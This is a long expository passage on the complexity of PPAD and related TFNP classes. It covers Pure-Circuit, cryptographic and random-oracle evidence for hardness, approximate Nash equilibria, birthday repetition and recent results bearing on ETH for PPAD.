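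For sorting, the logical gates must output the correct value whenever one input determines it. For example, an AND gate with inputs 0 and ⊥ must output 0. Deligkas and colleagues show that Pure-Circuit can be solved in polynomial time if either this requirement or the PURIFY gate is removed.

### How much error the proofs allow

In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, must use the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The gadgets for Pure-Circuit form such a game. If we scale payoffs so that each player's total ranges from 0 to 1, all the gadgets work for any ε < 1/3. Finding a well-supported ε-approximate equilibrium of a polymatrix game is therefore PPAD-hard for every ε < 1/3, even if each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

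This bound is exact for two actions per player, because a simple algorithm achieves ε = 1/3. If one of a player's actions is within 1/3 of the best whatever the others do, the algorithm fixes that action and removes the player. It repeats this until no such player is left, then has each remaining player choose each action with probability 1/2.

For a remaining player, the advantage of action 0 is how much more it earns than action 1. The maximum advantage over the other players' choices is more than 1/3, since otherwise action 1 would always be good enough. If the others all switch from the choices that give this maximum to their opposite actions, the advantage falls to its minimum, which is less than −1/3. If they instead each play both actions with equal probability, the advantage is the average of the maximum and minimum. Both lie between −1 and 1, so their average is between −1/3 and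 1/3, and both actions are good enough.

A less strict definition requires only that each player's average payoff be within ε of the best possible. Deligkas and colleagues proved that this version is hard for ε up to about 0.088, which left a large gap between that value and the 1/3 that the algorithm achieves.

They also used Pure-Circuit to show that generalised circuits are hard for every ε < 0.1. The problem is trivial when ε is at least 1/2, because setting every wire to 1/2 satisfies all gates. In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε between 0 and 1/6, and that a polynomial-time algorithm solves it for every constant ε of 1/6 or more.

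The hardness proof uses a PURIFY gate built from twelve gates of a generalised circuit, a construction that works as long as ε < 1/6. The algorithm for ε = 1/6 starts with all wires undecided and gradually uses the gates to deduce information about their outputs. Each wire moves through a few of seven possible states and never returns to an earlier one, so the process ends quickly. The final states determine the wires' values, which are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 5/6.

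An algorithm for ε = 1/6 does not automatically work for larger errors. Take a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5. With ε = 1/6, the input is too large to count as 0, so any output is allowed, but with ε = 0.2 the input counts as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos therefore had to adapt their algorithm for larger errors.

A hardness proof that needs a tolerance of 1/6 or more can't start from generalised circuits alone, unless all of PPAD is easy. It can start from Pure-Circuit instead, as the proof for polymatrix games does.

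### A recipe for other problems

Suppose we want to prove that it is hard to find equilibrium policies for a fleet of delivery robots. Each robot chooses between two routes, and its payoff depends on the choices of a few other robots.

The first task is to show that the problem is in PPAD. We can use a function from a later proof Nash gave of his theorem. It shifts probability toward actions that earn more than the player's current average. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters choose the stag with probability 1/2. The stag then earns 4 on average and the hare earns 1, so a hunter's average is 2.5 and the stag earns 1.5 more. The new probability of the stag is (0.5 + 1.5)/(1 + 1.5) = 0.8. In an equilibrium, no action earns more than the average, so the probabilities stay the same.

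*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* divides the space of mixed strategies into tiny pieces and uses an older algorithm that moves from piece to piece until it reaches an approximate fixed point. Each piece has at most one next piece and at most one previous piece, and both are easy to compute. The pieces therefore form an End-of-Line instance whose solutions are approximate equilibria.

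Next, we choose a source problem that is known to be hard and resembles the new one. Pure-Circuit suits the robots because each robot has two options. It remains PPAD-complete even if every wire is an input to only one gate, so we need only games where each robot interacts with at most three others. If the robots could always reach a solution by a series of improvements, a source problem from PLS or CLS would be a better choice.

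We then have to build the gates from payoffs that the new problem allows. The NOT gate needs one player whose payoff depends on a second player's action, while the second player's payoff doesn't depend on the first's. We can't build this gate if any two robots that interact always get the same payoff from their interaction. A robot that gains by switching routes then also raises the fleet's total payoff. This puts the problem in PLS, like congestion games, so it is unlikely to be PPAD-hard.

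Finally, we need a fast way to convert every solution of the new problem into a solution of the source problem. For the robots, we would assign 0 to a robot that always takes the first route, 1 to one that always takes the second, and ⊥ to one that mixes them. The conversion has to work for any equilibrium an algorithm might return. If it works only for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, we have shown only that this equilibrium is hard to find.

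## What reasons are there to believe that these classes are hard?

Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP makes any problem in TFNP hard, so theorists need other evidence. Much of it comes from cryptography, which already depends on certain computations being infeasible.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random outputs. It is a one-way permutation if it also maps a set onto itself without collisions. A fast algorithm for Pigeon, the complete problem for PPP, would invert any one-way permutation. For example, f(x) = 3<sup>x</sup> mod 7 maps the numbers 1 to 6 to 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To find the x with f(x) = 4, we make the function output f(1) = 3 whenever it would have output 4. Six inputs now share five outputs, and the only collision is between inputs 1 and 4, so x = 4. With 600-digit numbers, nobody has published a fast way to find x on an ordinary computer.

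PPP is hard if one-way permutations exist, a result that Hubáček and colleagues credit to Papadimitriou. This doesn't show that PPAD is hard, because an End-of-Line instance also needs a circuit that computes the previous string.

### Turning a computation into a line

Repeatedly squaring 2 modulo 1081 gives 4, 16, 256, 676, 794 and so on. Someone who knows that 1081 = 23 × 47 can use these factors to compute a later term without doing every squaring before it. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner conjectured that without the factors, the fastest way to get the result of T squarings is essentially to do them one after another, as Choudhuri, Hubacek and colleagues (2019) explain in *PPAD-Hardness via Iterated Squaring Modulo a Composite*.

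The numbers form a line, but going back from 676 to 256 requires a square root modulo 1081, which is hard to compute for large numbers without the factors. Bennett's method for reversible computation avoids this. We store a few values together with their positions on the line, and we may add or erase a value only while the one before it is also stored. (The starting number is always available.) We can undo either move, because we can recompute the value from its predecessor. Two stored values are enough to reach position 3:

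nothing → {4} → {4, 16} → {16} → {16, 256}.

With j stored values, we can reach position 2<sup>j</sup> − 1 in (3<sup>j</sup> − 1)/2 moves. A hundred stored values are enough for about 10<sup>30</sup> squarings, which take about 2.6 × 10<sup>47</sup> moves. A fixed schedule determines the next and the previous move, so the states form a line, as End-of-Line requires.

But there are also false states. Suppose a solver writes down {17} instead of {16}. The previous state is {4, 17}, which has no state before it because 4<sup>2</sup> isn't 17. So {4, 17} is the start of a stray line. It counts as a solution to End-of-Line, although it has nothing to do with the long computation.

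We therefore need a way to recognise false values. In Sink-of-Verifiable-Line (SVL), the input is a starting string v<sub>0</sub>, a length L, a circuit S that computes the next string, and a circuit W that checks positions. The promise is that W(v, i) = 1 exactly when v is the string that S produces from v<sub>0</sub> after i steps. The task is to find the string at position L.

In the reduction from SVL to End-of-Line, we isolate every state that contains a value that W rejects. Only one line remains, and the state at its end contains the string at position L. The number of moves made so far is a potential that rises along the line, so the instance belongs to UEOPL. If SVL is hard, so are UEOPL and all the classes that contain it, including CLS, PPAD, PLS, PPA and PPP.

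For plain squaring, nobody knows a suitable W. Checking that 794 is the number at position 5 seems to require repeating the squarings. To use SVL, cryptographers had to find long computations that come with a short proof of correctness at every step.

### From obfuscation to lattices

In 2015, Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen used a program with a secret key that determines a tag for each position on the line. Given a position and its tag, the program checks the tag and returns the tag for the next position. Anybody who could read the key could compute the last tag directly, so the program has to be obfuscated, meaning rewritten to hide the key but still work. They assumed indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two equally long programs that compute the same function.

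The existence of secure obfuscation is a strong assumption. In lecture slides on *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir*, Li and Gupta (2024) still considered obfuscation speculative because many proposed schemes had been broken.

The paper those slides present, by Choudhuri, Hubáček and colleagues (2019), avoids obfuscation. Its long computation counts the satisfying assignments of a formula, and the proofs come from the sumcheck protocol. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that a ∨ b has three satisfying assignments. They write the formula as a + b − ab, which is 1 for satisfying assignments and 0 otherwise. Alice adds its values for b = 0 and b = 1 and sends Bob the sum, a + 1. Bob adds the values of a + 1 for a = 0 and a = 1 and checks that he gets 1 + 2 = 3. He then picks a random number for a, say 5, and Alice has to prove that the sum for a = 5 is 6. With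 more variables, they continue in the same way, and at the end Bob evaluates the polynomial at a single point.

If Alice claimed that there were four satisfying assignments, she would have to send a different expression, such as 2a + 1. This equals a + 1 only at a = 0, so for any other value of a she would have to prove another false claim. At a = 5, she would have to prove that the sum is 11.

The Fiat–Shamir method removes Bob by having Alice apply a hash function to her own messages and use the output in place of his random numbers. This turns the conversation into a written proof that anyone can check. However, Alice could cheat by trying many false expressions until the hash function gives a convenient number. Choudhuri and colleagues prove that if no efficient algorithm can cheat this way in sumcheck, then any hard counting problem gives hard instances in CLS.

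Later work proved that certain hash functions are safe to use here if learning with errors (LWE) is hard. This is the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations, each with a small error. For example, if the secret numbers are s = 3 and t = 5, then 2s + 7t = 7 modulo 17, but the given equation might be 2s + 7t = 8. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to find the secret numbers. *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from Sub-exponential LWE*, a talk on work by Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang, describes a proof that PPAD is hard on average if LWE resists subexponential attacks, meaning attacks that take up to 2 to the power n<sup>c</sup> steps for some constant c > 0.

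The following table is based on the survey of these results by Batziou and colleagues:

| Year | Assumptions | Class named in the original result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Obfuscation that resists quasi-polynomial attacks (time n to a power of log n); one-way functions without collisions that resist subexponential attacks | PPAD |
| 2019 | Fiat–Shamir is safe for sumcheck; some counting problem is hard | CLS |
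| 2021 | LWE resists subexponential attacks | PPAD |
| 2022 | LWE and repeated squaring resist polynomial-time attacks | PPAD |
| 2023 | The Diffie–Hellman problem, in its yes-or-no form, resists subexponential attacks | PPAD |
| 2025 | LWE resists polynomial-time attacks; certain long computations with limited memory have no shortcut on average | PPAD |
| 2026 | The Short Integer Solution problem resists polynomial-time attacks; some search problem with a hidden solution is exponentially hard | PPAD |

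All of these results hold even for UEOPL, because they use SVL or a relaxed version of it. In the relaxed version, W may accept some false strings, which then count as solutions. This is harmless if finding one would require breaking the cryptography.

In the Short Integer Solution problem (SIS), we want small whole numbers, not all zero, that satisfy a system of equations modulo q. For example, 5x + 8y + 11z = 0 modulo 17 has the solution x = 1, y = −2, z = 1. Choudhuri's 2026 paper *PPAD hardness from SIS* includes a result with two assumptions, which Batziou and colleagues state as follows:

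- For κ random equations, no polynomial-size circuit has more than a negligible chance of finding a solution whose numbers are at most 2 to the power C(log κ)<sup>3</sup>, where C is a large constant.
- There is a way to generate puzzles with a hidden solution of ℓ bits such that, for some constant γ > 0, every circuit with at most 2<sup>γℓ</sup> gates solves them with probability at most 2<sup>−γℓ</sup>.

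Unlike most of the earlier work, this proof doesn't rely on public-key encryption, which lets people send secret messages without first sharing a key. Theorists would like to go further and show that PPAD is hard if one-way functions exist, since almost all of cryptography requires them.

### Problems that are hard on average

Hubáček and colleagues start from an even weaker assumption, that some problem in NP is hard on average. This means no polynomial-time algorithm decides random inputs noticeably better than guessing.

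Suppose a program turns a string r of n random bits into a formula D(r), which is satisfiable about half the time. Finding a satisfying assignment is hard, but it isn't a total problem, because about half the formulas have none. We therefore fix 2n strings s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>2n</sub> and accept a satisfying assignment for any of the formulas D(r ⊕ s<sub>i</sub>), where r ⊕ s<sub>i</sub> is r with its bits flipped wherever s<sub>i</sub> has a 1.

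With n = 100, each r has 200 formulas. If we choose the strings s<sub>i</sub> at random, the probability that all 200 formulas are unsatisfiable is about 2<sup>−200</sup> for any given r. There are only 2<sup>100</sup> possible values of r, so with overwhelming probability the same 200 strings give every r at least one satisfiable formula, which makes the problem total.

The new problem is also still hard. Given a random r, we can use a solver for the new problem to help decide whether D(r) is satisfiable. We pick one of the 200 strings s<sub>i</sub> at random and give the solver r ⊕ s<sub>i</sub>. One of its 200 formulas is then D(r), because flipping the same bits twice restores r. The input doesn't reveal which formula is D(r), so the solver returns an assignment for D(r) with probability 1/200. If it does, we know that D(r) is satisfiable, and otherwise we toss a coin. We are right 50.25%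 of the time. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* shows that the advantage over guessing is about 1/(4n) in general, and the assumption rules out an advantage of this size.

The solver sees r, the random bits that produced the formula, so the original problem must be hard even when these bits are known. It might not be, because a program could use its random bits to choose a satisfying assignment and then build a formula around it, so the bits would reveal the assignment. But an older theorem shows that if NP has a problem that is hard on average when the random bits are secret, it also has one that is hard on average when they are public.

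The remaining difficulty is to find strings s<sub>i</sub> that work for every r. Hubáček and colleagues give two versions of the theorem:

- If some problem in NP is hard on average, then so is some problem in TFNP/poly, where the definition of a problem may include a polynomially long piece of advice for each input length. Here the advice consists of the strings s<sub>i</sub>.
- If, in addition, some function is computable in time 2<sup>O(n)</sup> but needs Π<sub>2</sub>-circuits of size 2<sup>Ω(n)</sup>, then some problem in TFNP itself is hard on average.

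Π<sub>2</sub>-circuits can test statements of the form "for every string there is another string such that…", and the claim that the strings s<sub>i</sub> work for every r has this form. The extra assumption lets us find such strings s<sub>i</sub> in polynomial time without randomness.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, use neither advice nor an extra assumption, but reach a weaker conclusion. They prove that if some problem in NP is hard on average, then one-way functions exist or some problem in TFNP is hard on average. In both cases, we can efficiently generate instances that always have a solution but are hard to solve. With a one-way function f, we pick a random x, publish f(x), and ask for an input that gives this output. That alone doesn't put the problem in TFNP, because a string that is not an output of f has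 no solution, and there may be no quick way to recognize such strings.

There may be no simple way to turn one-way functions into hard TFNP problems. *One-Way Functions vs. TFNP* (Folwarczný, Göös and colleagues, 2023) studies black-box reductions, which use the one-way function without relying on how it works. Theorists conjecture that no such reduction exists, even if the function has no collisions. The paper rules out reductions that call a TFNP solver only once and don't evaluate the one-way function before that call.

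None of these results shows that PPAD is hard. According to Fleming and colleagues, nobody has derived even the worst-case hardness of any standard subclass of TFNP from one-way functions alone.

### Treating the circuits as black boxes

In the black-box model, where an algorithm can only query S and P, we can prove without any assumption that End-of-Line is hard. The proof uses an opponent who makes up the graph as the solver asks about it. If the solver asks about the last known string on the line, the opponent names an unused string as its successor, and if the solver asks about any other string, the opponent replies that it is isolated. Each question uses up at most one string, so the solver needs almost 2<sup>n</sup> questions to find an end.

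But real instances have small circuits, while the opponent may need a table with 2<sup>n</sup> rows to describe the graph. An algorithm that reads the circuits might exploit their small size. For example, suppose a program checks whether 100 bits satisfy 100 linear equations that have exactly one solution. Finding the solution by running the program could take 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, but somebody who reads the equations can solve them in about a million steps. The lower bound for End-of-Line would hold even if P = NP, in which case a fast algorithm that reads the circuits would exist.

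Fleming and colleagues study the random oracle model, a setting between these two extremes. Everyone can query the same random function, including the circuits in an instance. The solver can read the circuits but can learn the function's values only by querying it. This resembles cryptography with an ideal hash function. Their November 2026 paper proves that PPAD is hard on average in this model. A solver that makes polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of success, no matter how much it computes between them. Others had already proved the same for PLS, so CLS, the intersection of the two classes, is also hard.

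The proof uses a parity argument, which four points in a ring can illustrate. Each point has a bit, and a solution is a link between two points with equal bits. The bit changes an even number of times around the ring, and there are four links, so the number of links with equal bits is also even. If we set the bits at both ends of one link to 0 and forbid that link as an answer, another solution must exist.

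This small version is easy, because a random link has equal bits half the time. In the hard version, large sets of points replace the links, and strings of r bits replace the single bits. A set is a solution if, at every position, an even number of its strings have a 1, which happens with probability 2<sup>−r</sup>. The sets overlap so that the number of solutions is always even, but there are only a few sets for which a solver that makes few queries learns many of the strings. This proves that PPA is hard. For PPAD, Fleming and colleagues replace the parity argument with a sum in which each set has a plus or minus sign.

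They also prove that UEOPL behaves differently. For any efficient way of generating UEOPL instances in this model, a solver with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability at least 2/3 after polynomially many queries. The solver tries to find a point with a given potential without following the line. Either a few queries are enough to find such a point, or the instance often has two points with the same potential, which the solver can find and return as a violation solution. CLS doesn't accept such pairs as solutions, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

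UEOPL may still be hard, since the solver may need exponential time between queries. In the random oracle model, UEOPL is hard on average if counting satisfying assignments is. But the result shows that the random function alone isn't enough to make UEOPL hard.

### What would overturn the evidence

For PPAD and CLS, the cryptographic evidence is the most convincing. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would give at least a subexponential-time attack on both LWE and Diffie–Hellman. These two problems have little in common, and cryptographers have tried to break both for decades.

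But failure to find fast algorithms is limited evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a document from two years earlier that gives reasons for believing that SAT and two other well-known problems are hard. The first reason for each is that many people have failed to find a faster algorithm. The author noted at the time that this was not mathematical evidence, and now calls the document dated.

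The SAT algorithm of October 2026 also counts satisfying assignments, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity. It is far from polynomial time, so it doesn't refute the assumption behind the 2019 result. The algorithm does refute the second assumption in the SIS result for puzzles whose ℓ-bit solutions can be checked by a circuit of size proportional to ℓ, but not in general, because the formula for a puzzle may have many more than ℓ variables.

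A fast algorithm for LWE and SIS would remove the support for four of the seven results in the table. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum method for Module-LWE, a variant of LWE with additional structure. According to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers called the method "galactic" because it needs an impractical amount of computation at the sizes in use. The method does not settle whether an ordinary computer could solve LWE quickly. *No exponential quantum speedup for SIS<sup>∞</sup> anymore* (Kothari, O'Donnell and Wu, 2025) gives fast classical algorithms for versions of SIS that had seemed to require a quantum computer, but those versions lie outside the range that cryptographers normally use.

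The known cryptographic hardness results for PPAD all work by showing that UEOPL is hard, so a fast algorithm for UEOPL would refute the assumptions behind them all. It wouldn't affect the random-oracle result for PPAD, which Fleming and colleagues describe as the first that doesn't depend on UEOPL being hard. Nobody has yet proved such a result using a standard cryptographic assumption instead of a random function.

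The average-case evidence for TFNP would be much harder to overturn. That would require showing that every problem in NP is easy on typical inputs, which would also break almost all of cryptography. But this evidence does not rule out a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria, because the hard problem it provides may lie outside PPAD.

The query lower bounds prove that no method that only runs the circuits, such as following the line from its start, can be fast. A fast algorithm that reads the circuits would not contradict these bounds, but it would make them irrelevant to End-of-Line as it is normally defined.

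## Is an approximate solution easier to find?

The hardness proof for two-player games applies when the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. Many users would accept a fixed error. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy.

For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, and both players choose rock with probability 1/2, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 1/6. Each then earns 1/2 on average. The best deviation is to always play paper, which earns 2/3. Neither player can gain more than 1/6 by deviating, so these strategies form a 1/6-approximate equilibrium.

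### Sampling an equilibrium

If we draw six actions at random and get rock three times, paper twice and scissors once, the draws give probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player's probabilities come from a fairly small number of draws.

Take any exact equilibrium of a game with n actions per player. Draw k actions from each player's mixed strategy, where k is at least 12(ln n)/ε<sup>2</sup>, and give each draw a probability of 1/k. The new strategies usually form an ε-approximate equilibrium, for three reasons:

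1. The payoff of any one action against the opponent's draws is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1. It exceeds the action's payoff in the exact equilibrium by ε/2 or more with probability at most e<sup>−kε²/2</sup>.
2. A player's own average payoff changes by ε/2 or more with probability at most 4e<sup>−kε²/8</sup>.
3. In the exact equilibrium, no action earned more than the player's average payoff. If every action has gained less than ε/2 and the average has fallen by less than ε/2, no deviation gains as much as ε.

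With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, k is about 8,290. The probability in the first step is 10<sup>−18</sup> for each action, and in the second step it is about 0.00013 for each player. Adding these up for all 2,000 actions and both players gives less than 0.0003, so some result of the draws must work.

We can't make the draws without knowing the exact equilibrium, but an algorithm can try every possible result. There are at most n<sup>k</sup> results per player, and each pair is easy to check. For a fixed ε, this takes quasi-polynomial time, n<sup>O(log n)</sup>.

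The sampling method is still far too slow to use. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, there are about 10<sup>1,375</sup> results per player if we ignore the order of the draws, so there are about 10<sup>2,750</sup> pairs. Finding an exact equilibrium takes less work, because there are only about 10<sup>602</sup> pairs of action sets to test by linear programming. The constant 12 is larger than necessary, but even 1,850 draws, roughly the fewest that these inequalities allow, leave about 10<sup>1,600</sup> pairs. Sampling takes less work than the exact method only for larger games. With a million actions per player and the same error, it checks about 10<sup>73,550</sup> pairs, compared with 10<sup>602,060</sup> for the exact method.

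The search can also target equilibria with high payoffs. Lipton and colleagues show that some result of the draws also keeps each player's payoff within ε of that player's payoff in the exact equilibrium. So if some equilibrium pays both players at least 0.8, the search finds an approximate one that pays both at least 0.8 − ε. Deciding whether an exact equilibrium with a given minimum payoff exists is NP-complete. But for a fixed ε, finding the corresponding approximate equilibrium isn't NP-hard unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

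Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. To reach an error of 1/2, let the first player pick any action and the second play a best reply to it. The first player then plays the original action half the time and a best reply to the second player's action the other half. Each player does as well as possible in one half of the cases and loses at most 1 in the other, so the average loss is at most 1/2. The best polynomial-time guarantee for two players is now about 0.3095, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

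### Why quasi-polynomial time may be necessary

For a fixed ε, the two-player problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard. If it were, the sampling algorithm would solve End-of-Line in quasi-polynomial time. Theorists can at most hope to show that the problem requires quasi-polynomial time, and to do so they have to assume that End-of-Line takes roughly exponential time.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured that End-of-Line requires time 2<sup>Ω̃(n)</sup> when S and P work on strings of n bits and have at most Õ(n) gates each. Here Ω(n) means at least cn and O(n) means at most Cn, for some positive constants c and C. The tilde allows an extra factor that is a power of log n, so a lower bound of 2<sup>n/log n</sup> would be enough. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*,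 calls the conjecture "ETH for PPAD", after the Exponential Time Hypothesis for SAT, and uses n for the size of the two circuits' description.

Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved that there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of an n × n game takes time n to the power (log n)<sup>1−o(1)</sup>, where o(1) tends to 0 as n grows. This nearly matches the running time of the sampling algorithm. But the theorem shows only that some such ε exists, and leaves open whether there are polynomial-time algorithms for errors between that constant and 0.3095.

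The proof turns an End-of-Line instance of size n into a game with about N = 2<sup>√n</sup> actions per player. For n = 10,000, each player has about 2<sup>100</sup> actions. An algorithm that runs in time N<sup>log N</sup> would take about (2<sup>100</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 2<sup>10,000</sup> steps on this game, roughly as many as trying every string in the original problem. A much faster algorithm for games would therefore refute ETH for PPAD.

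The 2015 paper explains where the square root comes from. We start from a polymatrix game with 10,000 players on each side, in which each player has two actions and three neighbours, all on the other side. Alice plays for one side and Bob for the other. Choosing actions for all 10,000 players at once would give too many combinations, so each side is divided into 100 blocks of 100 players. Alice and Bob each pick one block and an action for every player in it, which gives each of them 100 × 2<sup>100</sup> possible actions.

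Each block has 300 links to the 100 blocks on the other side, so Alice's block and Bob's have three links between them on average. These links determine Alice's and Bob's payoffs. With blocks of ten players, most pairs of blocks would have no links. Theorists call the method birthday repetition because two random groups of √n people out of n are likely to overlap, just as two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday.

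Alice might also ignore the blocks she does badly in. To prevent this, she and Bob play hide-and-seek at the same time. Bob names half of Alice's blocks and wins if her block is among them, so she has to use all her blocks about equally often. Bob has to use all of his about equally often too.

### A PCP theorem for PPAD

In birthday repetition, making bad choices for 1% of her players lowers Alice's payoff by only about 1%, which a fixed ε may permit. The method therefore works only if the original game is hard even when a small fraction of its players may do anything.

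The PCP theorem establishes this kind of hardness for SAT. A PCP, or "probabilistically checkable proof", is a proof that one can check by reading a few random places. The theorem implies that we can translate any formula into another that is either satisfiable or so far from satisfiable that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. In the second case, checking a few random clauses is likely to reveal a violation.

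A total problem has no unsatisfiable instances, so the PCP conjecture for PPAD is about solutions with mistakes. It uses generalised circuits, whose gates may form loops. Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that, for some constants ε and δ above 0, End-of-Line reduces to finding values for the wires of such a circuit so that at most a fraction δ of the gates have an error of more than ε. The reduction has to recover an end of a line from these values, even though the wrong gates aren't known in advance.

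They also required the reduction to be quasilinear, meaning that its output is longer than its input by at most a factor of a power of log n. A reduction that squared the size could still prove PPAD-hardness, but its output would be too large for birthday repetition. If a circuit problem of size m takes time 2 to the power m<sup>α</sup>, then the two-player game with N actions takes time N to the power (log N)<sup>2α−1</sup>. This is more than polynomial only if α is above 1/2, and squaring the size reduces α from 1 to 1/2.

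Rubinstein's 2016 proof avoids the conjecture by using similar techniques inside the reduction. It encodes each string on the line with an error-correcting code. The codewords of any two strings differ in a large fraction of their coordinates, so a string can still be identified despite a few errors. A checker for SAT can reject a proof that is far from every codeword, but rejection is not possible in a total problem. At points far from every codeword, Rubinstein's function instead moves in a fixed default direction, which creates no false solutions.

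In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture in its quasilinear form. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists the result as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Birthday repetition now gives a lower bound of n<sup>Ω̃(log n)</sup> for some fixed ε, assuming only ETH for PPAD. This is slightly better than Rubinstein's bound, because the exponent is smaller than log n by at most a factor of a power of log log n.

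The theorem also has consequences for markets. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets buy goods at prices that match supply and demand. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) showed that, if the PCP conjecture is true, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for a broad class of these markets, even when buyers accept slightly less than the best bundle they can afford. The paper also proved the converse, so any proof of this hardness would also prove the conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) used the conjecture in a similar way for markets that allocate items without real money.

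The fraction δ can't be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found a polynomial-time algorithm that solves generalised circuits for every constant ε > 0 whenever more than a fifth of the gates may fail. It leaves some gates unsatisfied to break the circuit into pieces of constant size, then solves each piece by exhaustive search.

### Smaller and larger errors

The sampling algorithm's exponent contains 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, so halving the error makes the exponent four times as large. Golowich (2026) proved in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that this growth is nearly unavoidable, assuming both the PCP conjecture and ETH for PPAD. For errors that tend to 0 more slowly than 1/√N, no algorithm runs in time N to the power ((log N)/ε<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1−c</sup>, for any constant c > 0. The PCP conjecture has since been proved, so the result now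 depends only on ETH for PPAD.

Birthday repetition with equal blocks gives only 1/ε in the exponent. Golowich instead gives Alice a few large blocks and Bob many small ones. Alice would normally need an action for every combination of choices in a large block, but Golowich shows that a much smaller selection of actions is enough, because Alice can approximate the others by mixing the selected ones.

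Any strategies form a 1-approximate equilibrium, since nobody can gain more than 1 by changing strategy. But in October 2026 Deng and colleagues proved, assuming ETH for PPAD, that for every fixed ε < 1 there is a number of players C for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes roughly quasi-polynomial time. This holds even if a fixed fraction of the players, however close to 1, may gain more than ε.

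The proof starts from a game in which finding a solution with a small error is already hard, and builds a new game with C players. Each player in the new game chooses a sequence of t combinations of actions from the old game. In each of t rounds, a filter scores the combinations by how much their actions earn against everybody's choices, and takes weight away from low-scoring sequences until only a fraction q of the total is left. A player earns 1 if its sequence never loses weight, and 0 otherwise.

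With q = 0.9 and t = 50, the average payoff is at most 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005. Suppose no round yields an approximate equilibrium of the old game. Then some sequence scores so well in every round that it almost certainly keeps its weight, and any player who switched to it would earn almost 1. The players can therefore gain almost 1 on average, far more than ε. So if they are in an ε-approximate equilibrium of the new game, some round must yield an approximate equilibrium of the old game.

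C has to grow as ε approaches 1, because polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error of 1 − 1/k in games with k players. With ten players, for example, an error of 0.9 is easy to achieve. The result therefore doesn't show that an error of 0.1 is hard to achieve in games with two players.

### What the new SAT algorithms change

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with at most three literals per clause) needs time 2<sup>cn</sup> for formulas with n variables. OpenAI's SAT algorithm of October 2026 refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of that refutation without human input.

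The new algorithms also apply to End-of-Line, because we can write "x is an end of a line" as a short formula. Suppose S and P have n gates in total and work on strings of m bits. The formula has these variables:

- m variables for the bits of x;
- 2n variables for the gates that compute S(x), P(S(x)), P(x) and S(P(x)), since we need two copies of each circuit;
- about 5m variables for extra gates that compare P(S(x)) and S(P(x)) with x and check whether x is 00…0.

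A few clauses make each variable equal the output of its gate. For an OR gate with inputs u and v and output w, they are

(¬u ∨ w) ∧ (¬v ∨ w) ∧ (u ∨ v ∨ ¬w).

The last clause requires x to be a solution. With 1,000 gates and 100 bits, the formula has about 2,600 variables. It is always satisfiable, and fixing one variable at a time gives a satisfying assignment, which contains an end of a line.

If m is at most n, the formula has fewer than 8n variables, so the new algorithms solve End-of-Line in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). A version of ETH for PPAD with a lower bound of 2<sup>Ω(n)</sup> for circuits with n gates would therefore be false. The published version has a lower bound of only 2<sup>Ω̃(n)</sup>, which allows for polylogarithmic factors in the exponent. It would still hold if End-of-Line took time 2<sup>n/log n</sup>, for example, which for large n is less than the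 new algorithms take. Deng and colleagues note in a footnote that the refutations of ETH do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD because its original form already permits such factors.

The linear size of the translation matters because if the circuits had m<sup>2</sup> gates, the formula would have more than m<sup>2</sup> variables, and the new algorithms would be slower than trying all 2<sup>m</sup> strings. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that these algorithms also give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because its translation into 3-SAT needs too many variables.

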